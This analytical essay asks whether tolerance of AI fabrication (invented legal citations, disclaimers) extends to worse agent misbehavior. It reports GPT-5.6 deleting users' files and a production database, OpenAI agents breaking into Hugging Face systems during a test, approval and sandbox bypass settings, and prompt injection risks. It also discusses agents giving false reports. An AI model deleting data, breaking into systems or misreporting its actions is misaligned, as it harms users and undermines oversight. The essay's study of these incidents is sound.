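Courts often order training. Wilkins had to take his three-hour course, and a bankruptcy lawyer in Illinois had to pay towards a $5,500 sanction and attend a conference session on the dangers of AI. Nobody seems to have published figures on whether lawyers who take these courses check more afterwards. Wilkins's own remedy is to have "a human with a law degree" check every citation and quotation before filing, which deals more directly with what went wrong.

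Some courts have set fines for each error. The Oregon Court of Appeals (2025) fined a lawyer $500 for each invented citation and $1,000 for each false quotation. Predictable fines are fairer than the current practice, in which similar errors can lead to a warning or a suspension. They also let lawyers bargain over their penalties. An order of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana describes a lawyer who argued that, because he had only two inaccurate citations and had been frank about using AI, he deserved less than the $1,000 fine, AI course and disciplinary referral an earlier offender had received.

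Fee awards are usually larger than fines, and they also give opposing lawyers a reason to check every citation, which raises the chance of getting caught. Opposing lawyers do much of the detecting, and a fine paid to the court doesn't cover their costs. In the *Jackson Hospital* case, the offending lawyer's firm paid more than $55,000 toward the opponent's fees. In April 2026 an Oregon appeals court offered fees as an alternative to fines for the first time in that jurisdiction, according to *Oregon Lawyer Ordered To Pay Attorney Fees For Use Of AI* (Perez, 2026). Fee awards won't help where both sides are careless or the offender has no money.

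Referral to a disciplinary body threatens a lawyer's license, which should matter more than a $1,000 fine, but Langham counts only 21 referrals among the 668 US cases of early 2026. Dismissal or default judgment is harsher still, but it falls on clients, who may not have known how their lawyer worked. The Oregon Supreme Court first addressed false AI citations in June 2026, striking filings in two cases. The winery case and the appeals court's schedule of fines came earlier, though news of them may have reached the people who wrote those filings too late.

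Oregon's experience is typical of the evidence on all these measures. Courts announce a penalty, more cases surface, and nobody can tell whether there would have been even more without the penalty. The worldwide fall that Keckley reports could be an early sign of deterrence. It could also come from chatbots that search the web and invent fewer cases, or from judges who are tired of the subject and strike bad citations without writing about them, which would keep those citations off Charlotin's list.

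Courts could also check citations themselves when a brief arrives. Software could compare each citation with a database and return the brief within minutes if a case did not exist, so an invented case would almost never reach a judge. Charlotin already sells lawyers a checker of this kind, called Pelaikan, according to *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026), so he has a commercial interest in the problem he documents. Lee would welcome such tools for obvious fabrications but doubts that technology alone will be enough. On LawDistrict's figures, checking that a case exists would catch about half of the errors, and somebody would still have to read the cases to find the rest.

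## Whether tolerance of fabrication extends to worse misbehavior

If people have learned to live with invented answers, they may bring the same tolerance to agents, whose errors can take effect immediately. An invented court case does no harm until a lawyer files it, but an agent can delete a folder, send an email or log in to another company's computer before anyone has read its output.

Security researcher Johann Rehberger made a related argument in a December 2025 essay, applying Diane Vaughan's idea of the normalization of deviance, which came from her study of the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle broke apart in 1986, killing seven people, after a rubber seal called an O-ring failed in one of its boosters. Engineers had known about the problem for years, but shuttles with damaged seals kept returning safely, and NASA came to accept the damage.

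*The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) is a comment that quotes the main points of the essay with the same title. Language models do not follow instructions consistently, especially when an attacker has hidden instructions in the material they read (prompt injection). Companies let the models' output trigger consequential actions anyway. Usually nothing goes wrong, so over time companies relax or skip human oversight, reasoning that "it worked last time". They take the absence of a successful attack as proof of good security.

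In these passages Rehberger is writing about companies, not chatbot users, and the belief he criticizes is nearly the opposite of acclimatization. The companies act as if AI were reliable, whereas acclimatized users know it isn't and have stopped minding. Both may leave an agent unsupervised, but a reminder that AI makes mistakes could correct only the companies' error.

The argument can still be extended to users, and it is strongest if the tolerated fault and the dangerous one are the same, as they were on Challenger. A chatbot that invents a case and an agent that deletes the wrong folder have both produced something plausible that doesn't match the world. A person decides whether to act on the chatbot's output, so most of its errors do little harm. After hundreds of such errors, users conclude that AI errors are minor. If a company then connects the same model to their files, that conclusion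 becomes false, even if the model is wrong no more often than before. Users who know that deleting a folder is serious can still make this mistake by continuing to treat AI output as they always have.

Tolerance could spread from fabrication to worse misbehavior in several ways. People may ignore an agent's warnings because they look like every other message. Vendors and users may excuse deletion, deception or unauthorized access as they excuse false answers, by saying that AI makes mistakes. Or people may give agents more authority because earlier errors did them little harm.

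### Warnings that look alike

The best experimental evidence concerns warnings. In the 2019 experiment behind *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance and colleagues paid 600 people to sort pictures of Batman into cartoons and photographs. After each picture, a small box showed the person's score, and they had to click "continue" to dismiss it. Once, a browser security message appeared instead of the box. Some people got it after their first picture, before they had seen any score boxes, and others after their fifteenth, when they had dismissed 14. The researchers had told them that the pictures came from random outside websites, so the message seemed real.

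Two of the four security messages looked much like the score box. The percentages below are approximate because they come from the odds in the paper's statistical model.

| Security message | Similar to the score box? | Clicked through when shown first | Clicked through after 14 score boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share your location | Yes | 25% | 46% |
| Install a browser extension | Yes | 25% | 39% |
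| Save a program | No | 3% | 3% |
| Open a spreadsheet containing macros | No | 13% | 8% |

People responded to the location request about 1.1 seconds faster when it came after 14 score boxes than when it came at the start. Their habituation to the boxes had apparently generalized to a message they hadn't yet seen in the experiment. A fifth of the participants saw a picture of a yellow duck instead of a security message. They responded to it no faster after the boxes, which suggests that the others weren't simply tired.

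Only the location result is strong. The extension result reached significance on a one-tailed test (p = 0.047), which looks only for a change in the expected direction. The finding that habituation did not spread to the dissimilar messages is also uncertain. So few people clicked through the message about saving a program that the data are consistent with anything from a sevenfold fall to a sevenfold rise in the odds of clicking through. People also responded to that message about half a second faster after the score boxes. Vance and colleagues treat this as no difference, but its p-value of 0.021 would normally be considered significant. Habituation may therefore spread somewhat further than they conclude.

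Vance and colleagues published a follow-up in December 2025 with two field experiments and a brain-imaging study. They argue that habituation to ordinary notifications can carry over to security warnings even when people can consciously tell the two apart, because the process is unconscious. Making the warning look different or requiring a different response to it reduced the effect.

Agents that ask for approval produce the kind of repetition these experiments studied. Most coding agents, which write and run programs, ask users by default to confirm almost every action. A user who has approved 40 harmless requests, such as to read a file or run a test, will probably pay less attention to an identical-looking request to delete a folder. The disclaimer under a chatbot's text box is much less likely to cause this inattention, because users don't have to click it and it looks nothing like a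 request for permission.

In a survey after the experiment, participants rated the security messages as more worrying than the score box, whether they had seen them early or late. This is a narrower measure than tolerance of misbehavior.

### How companies word warnings about agents

Microsoft has begun testing agents in Windows that can click, type and scroll in a user's programs. Its support page *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), first published on 16 October, warns that AI models "occasionally may hallucinate and produce unexpected outputs". The next sentence warns that prompt injection could make an agent send the user's data to an attacker or install malware. Microsoft used the same wording in a blog post, *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025).

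Microsoft presents hallucination as a limitation of the models and prompt injection as a separate, "novel" security risk, but it describes hallucination, the familiar problem, first. A reader who is used to dismissing hallucination might dismiss the warning about malware too, or might be alarmed because malware is new to the list. Microsoft's page doesn't show which reaction is more common.

PC Gamer's *Microsoft confirms that its new AI agent in Windows 11 hallucinates* has the subheading "Hallucinating, hack-prone operating systems are the new normal." This describes both hallucination and vulnerability to hacking as normal, which fits the argument about acclimatization, but it is plainly a complaint from a journalist who was not reassured.

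The support page is more informative than "AI can make mistakes" because it describes specific harms and how they could happen. Microsoft leaves the feature off by default, and only an administrator can turn it on. The pop-up that appears when they do is vaguer. According to Windows Report's *Microsoft Confirms Windows 11 Agentic Features Comes With Security Risks*, it warns that the features "may impact the performance or security of your device". Someone who reads only the pop-up won't learn that an agent could leak their documents. Turning the feature on also enables it for everyone else who uses the computer, including people who never saw the pop-up.

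BGR's *Microsoft Issues Warning To Windows 11 Users* quotes advice to enable the features only "if you understand the security implications". Like "Check important info", this leaves a difficult judgment to the user. Few people at home can estimate how likely a document is to contain hidden instructions, or whether their agent would follow them. The contracts go further. Treude found that Anthropic's terms, for example, already put its agents' actions at the user's own risk.

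In a later preview version, Windows users could decide separately for each agent whether it could open six common folders, including Documents and Pictures. They could always allow access, never allow it, or have Windows ask every time. Asking every time gives users the most control over each task, but they may soon approve the repeated messages without reading them. Always allowing access avoids the messages but lets the agent read and change those files at any time.

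### The files that GPT-5.6 deleted

OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models on 9 July 2026, and within days users reported that one of them had deleted their data. Slashdot describes a user who lost almost all the files on his Mac. The software engineer Bruno Lemos then reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the models, had deleted his entire production database, the live data behind a working service. According to it-daily's *Directory Change Triggered Failure*, he said that no other model had ever done this to him and that it wasn't safe.

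Thibault Sottiaux, who leads engineering for OpenAI's coding agent Codex, replied on 16 July in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026). He said OpenAI had investigated "a handful" of reports. In most of them, Codex had full access to the user's computer and was running without automatic review or a sandbox, a barrier that limits what a program can reach.

The technical cause was a mix-up between two folders. On many computers, HOME refers to the folder that holds the user's own files. The model tried to make HOME point to a temporary folder instead. In Sottiaux's words, it then "makes an honest mistake" and deletes the user's home folder.

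The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that OpenAI said the deletions should not happen even in the unprotected mode. The company began adding safeguards, started steering users towards safer settings, and promised a fuller account of what had gone wrong.

"Mistake" seems fair as a technical description, since the model apparently confused one folder with another, as human programmers have also done. Nobody seems to have accused the model of lying, but people say "honest mistake" to ask forgiveness for a colleague who meant well. The phrase may draw attention away from the company, which had sold a product that could erase a user's files by mixing up one label.

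Journalists have made similar excuses. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT 5.3 Codex erases entire hard drive thanks to tiny error* describes an earlier case in which a Reddit user wanted to clear some temporary folders. The AI wrote a script that wiped the drive because of a misplaced backslash. Notebookcheck called the error a simple "typo" that could have happened to anyone.

The people who lost data in July 2026 were less forgiving. Lemos publicly called the model unsafe, although he knew that software has faults. The AI Incident Database's collected coverage includes an article by The Register with "honest mistake" in quotation marks in the headline. So a vendor used the excuse, but there is no sign that it persuaded these victims. Users who had lost nothing may have accepted it more easily, and their opinions wouldn't appear in a list of complaints.

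### Giving agents full access

Willison's *2025* (2025), a review of the year in language models, explains why users might let an agent work without a sandbox or approvals. An agent that doesn't stop to ask for permission "feels like a completely different product". The Codex setting for this has a warning in its name, "dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox". Users can also type the shorter "yolo", for "you only live once".

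Willison works this way all the time, although he has written about the risks for years. "It hasn't burned me yet", he writes, and adds that this is the problem. He is only one, unusually expert user, but his example shows that a person can know the risk well and still relax. Many chatbot users similarly expect errors but don't check for them.

Turning off approvals is sometimes reasonable. Suppose that answering an agent's requests takes 20 minutes a day, and that a serious deletion would destroy 40 hours of work. Even if the approvals prevented every deletion, they would save time only if the risk were above 1 in 120 per day, since 20 minutes is 1/120 of 40 hours. With good backups, a deletion might destroy only two hours of work, and the risk would have to be above 1 in 6 per day.

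Users rarely know the risk, and they can infer less from a record without accidents than they might think. If the daily risk were 1 in 120, about 37% of users would get through 120 days without a deletion. By a common rule of thumb, a user with no accidents in n days can rule out, with 95% confidence, only a daily risk above about 3/n. After 120 safe days, the risk could still be as high as 1 in 40, three times the level at which approvals become worthwhile.

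People also tend to take too much comfort from such records. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues found that people who learned about gambles by trying them chose as if rare outcomes were less likely than they really were, partly because many had seen the rare outcome seldom or never in their small sample.

OpenAI's "handful" of reports is similarly hard to interpret. According to Willison, Sottiaux had announced four days before his statement that the company's agent products had reached 6 million active users. A handful is a tiny share of 6 million, but most of the risk fell on people who ran Codex with full access and no sandbox, and Sottiaux's statement doesn't include their number. Some people who lost files also may not have reported it.

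There is good reason to think that people supervise agents less after using them without incident, but this doesn't require any tolerance of fabrication. Willison skips approvals because agents haven't harmed him, and Lemos compared GPT-5.6 with the good record of other models. Someone who had never seen a chatbot invent anything might grant the same access for the same reason, while someone who had seen many inventions might be more careful. This evidence supports Rehberger's argument about complacency better than the claim that invented answers and disclaimers have prepared users to accept worse misbehavior.

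Developers can reduce the danger without relying on anyone to watch the agent closely. Some coding agents run on the developer's computers instead of the user's, so they can't delete the user's personal files even when they work without approvals. That doesn't protect a database or an email account that the user connects to the agent.

### Misconduct that grows by small steps

If AI misbehavior gets worse gradually, people may fail to notice that it has become serious. A well-known experiment on human misconduct appears to support this, but one of the two researchers who published it no longer believes the result.

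Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, had 76 people approve or reject estimates of the money in a jar of pennies. To approve an estimate, they had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was accurate to within 10%. The jars held about $10 throughout. Half the participants saw estimates that stayed near $10 for ten rounds and then jumped to $14, while the other half saw estimates that rose by about 40 cents a round to the same level. Over the last six rounds, when both groups saw the same inflated estimates, people approved 52% of them after the gradual rise and 24% after the jump.

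Approvers received 4% of any estimate they approved, but a random check caught one bad approval in ten, and the penalty was $5. Wrongly approving a $14 estimate therefore earned 56 cents and led to an average penalty of 50 cents. With so little to gain or lose, even a small doubt about the true amount could have changed someone's decision. In a second experiment, people who had seen the gradual rise also made higher estimates of their own ($11.14 on average, compared with $10.23), so some of them may have misjudged the jars instead of knowingly accepting a false figure.

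In February 2025, Bazerman wrote that he no longer stands by the paper and that a direct replication of one of its studies, in which he took part, did not confirm the original results. He posted this on Many Co-Authors, a website where researchers who published with Francesca Gino describe the origin of their data. The site also records that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies and that Bazerman never had access to the raw data. The 2009 figures should therefore carry almost no weight.

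Other research on gradual misconduct is divided. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* describes four experiments by David Welsh and colleagues in which getting away with small infractions made it easier for people to justify larger ones. But Jacobs's *We Don't Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior* reports another four experiments in which people moved into corrupt behavior abruptly. Both sets of experiments studied people's own misconduct. Tolerating a machine's misconduct is different because the observer doesn't have to justify their own behavior.

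Even if the small-steps theory is right, it predicts little tolerance for a sudden break-in. It fits better if an agent first edits a file nobody asked it to touch, later reorganizes a folder, and eventually deletes documents it judges unnecessary, because each step would seem only slightly larger than something the user had already let pass.

### Intent, harm and surprise

In *Crime and Punishment* (2008), the psychologist Fiery Cushman found that people judge how wrong an act is mainly by what the person believed and intended, but give more weight to the harm it caused when deciding on punishment. If people judge AI systems in a similar way, they will see a break-in as a different kind of act from an invented footnote, rather than a larger version of the same mistake, because the break-in seems to involve a purpose and has a victim.

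This also explains the appeal of "honest mistake". The phrase implies there was no bad intent, so it works best for events that look accidental, such as deleting the wrong folder. It would sound odd if an agent had searched for a password, used it and hidden the evidence.

An agent's false report that a deleted file is safe is harder to classify, because the user can't tell from the report alone whether it is a lie or another hallucination. Users who are accustomed to fabrication already call plausible but false statements "hallucinations", which sounds harmless, so tolerance seems more likely to spread to false reports than to deletion or break-ins. That would be a serious problem, because people who supervise an agent often depend on its own account of what it has done.

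A new kind of event can also get a full response from people who have stopped reacting to a familiar one, as the duck did in the Batman experiment. In a related effect called dishabituation, the new event also revives the response to the familiar one. A break-in by an AI might alarm people who no longer react to invented sources. It might also make them more suspicious of ordinary answers for a while, which would be dishabituation. Both effects might fade if break-ins became familiar too.

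The reaction to an attack in July 2026 suggests that serious misbehavior can still cause alarm. During a test, OpenAI's agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI (2026) handled this as a security incident. It worked with outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, and arranged for two AI safety organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the agents' behavior. OpenAI published its first notice on 21 July, five days after Sottiaux had described the file deletions as an honest mistake, so the company was evidently able to treat an accidental deletion and a break-in differently.

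In August, OpenAI said it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation into the attack. More than 1,100 AI workers also signed a letter. The Federal Trade Commission was also investigating OpenAI and other AI companies, but Axios reports that this inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack, so it can't have been a reaction to that disclosure.

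These responses came from a company, officials and people in the industry, so they show that institutions had not become indifferent. Ordinary users may have reacted differently or never heard about the attack. The letter is slightly better evidence about users, because AI workers probably use these systems more than almost anyone, and heavy use had not made the signatories indifferent. But their work also helps them understand what such an attack means, and we can't infer from the number of signatures what colleagues who didn't sign thought.

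Another episode that month did involve users. A coding tool from the AI company xAI could upload the whole folder it was run in to the company's storage. One user said it had taken login keys, a password database, documents and photographs. Willison describes a severe backlash, after which xAI disabled the feature and promised to delete the data. People who use such a tool are likely to be experienced with AI, and they objected at once. But they objected to how a company had built its product, and they might have been more lenient if an agent had uploaded the files by mistake.

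### What continued use can and cannot show

ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, two months after the attack, but this doesn't show that they had all heard of the attack and didn't care. Someone who uses a chatbot to draft letters may see no connection to a break-in during a company's internal test. Others may be worried but still need the letter. A change in how people use agents, such as withdrawing access to their files after news of an incident, would be better evidence of how they reacted.

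Polls could help if they separated heavy users from occasional ones and asked about unauthorized acts as well as mistakes. The survey by Google and the Ad Council linked familiarity with AI to both expecting mistakes and trusting the results. People familiar with AI may have grown used to errors, or they may have learned which tasks it does well. The reported questions concerned mistakes in AI output, so they don't show what these people would think of an agent that deleted a folder or lied about it.

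Even with a better poll, it would be hard to tell whether heavy use makes people more tolerant. People who find AI alarming are less likely to become heavy users, and some heavy users may stop after a bad experience. If the remaining heavy users were more tolerant, they might have been that way before they started using AI heavily.

### An experiment with a staged deletion

None of the studies above measures whether tolerance of fabrication spreads to worse acts. An experiment could test this by having people who rarely use AI assistants work with one for three weeks. For half of them, chosen at random, the assistant would invent a source in about one answer in ten. The researchers would point out each invention the next day, so that people knew about it but suffered little harm from it. The other half would get an assistant whose sources were all real. Within each group, a random half would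 see "AI can make mistakes" under every answer, and the rest would see no disclaimer.

At the end, everyone would use the same agent to organize a folder of notes and pictures they had made during the study. They would first choose how much access to give it and tell it to keep everything. The agent would then delete part of the folder and list the deletion in its log. It would also tell some participants that it had deleted nothing. The researchers would keep a hidden copy and return the files afterwards.

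The researchers would record how much access people granted, how long they looked at the agent's permission requests, and whether they noticed the deletion. They would then show everyone the log and ask how serious the deletion was, what had caused it, and whether the agent should keep its access. These measures would distinguish three ways tolerance might spread. People might grant more access after errors that did little harm, read requests less carefully after weeks of disclaimers, or notice the deletion and excuse it as the sort of thing AI does.

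Another group should see an ordinary file-sorting program delete the same files. If people who had seen many invented sources were more lenient towards the agent but not the ordinary program, they would have become more tolerant of AI in particular. If they were more lenient towards both, they might have been tired of the study. They might instead be stricter, granting the agent less access and withdrawing it sooner.

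Suppose 60% of people not exposed to fabrication would withdraw the agent's access, compared with 50% of those exposed. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% threshold, the researchers would need about 385 people in each group, or 770 in total, not counting those who saw the ordinary program. They could use the same people to compare disclaimers with no disclaimers. Testing whether disclaimers change the effect of fabrication would take about four times as many people, if that change were also 10 percentage points.

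A staged deletion of study notes is much milder than losing a business's database, and three weeks is much shorter than years of use. Researchers also couldn't ethically let an agent break into a real company to test participants' reactions, so they would have to rely on written descriptions, which measure only what people say they would do.

Researchers could also run a cheaper first experiment using written descriptions. Some participants would read a short account of the GPT-5.6 deletions, and others would read about an agent that broke into another company's systems. In each group, half would see a technical explanation with Sottiaux's phrase "honest mistake", and half would see the explanation alone. Everyone would then say whether the agent's vendor should pay for the damage and whether they would give the agent access to their own files. If the phrase made people more lenient about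 the deletions but not the break-in, that would suggest vendors could not use the excuse for much worse misbehavior.
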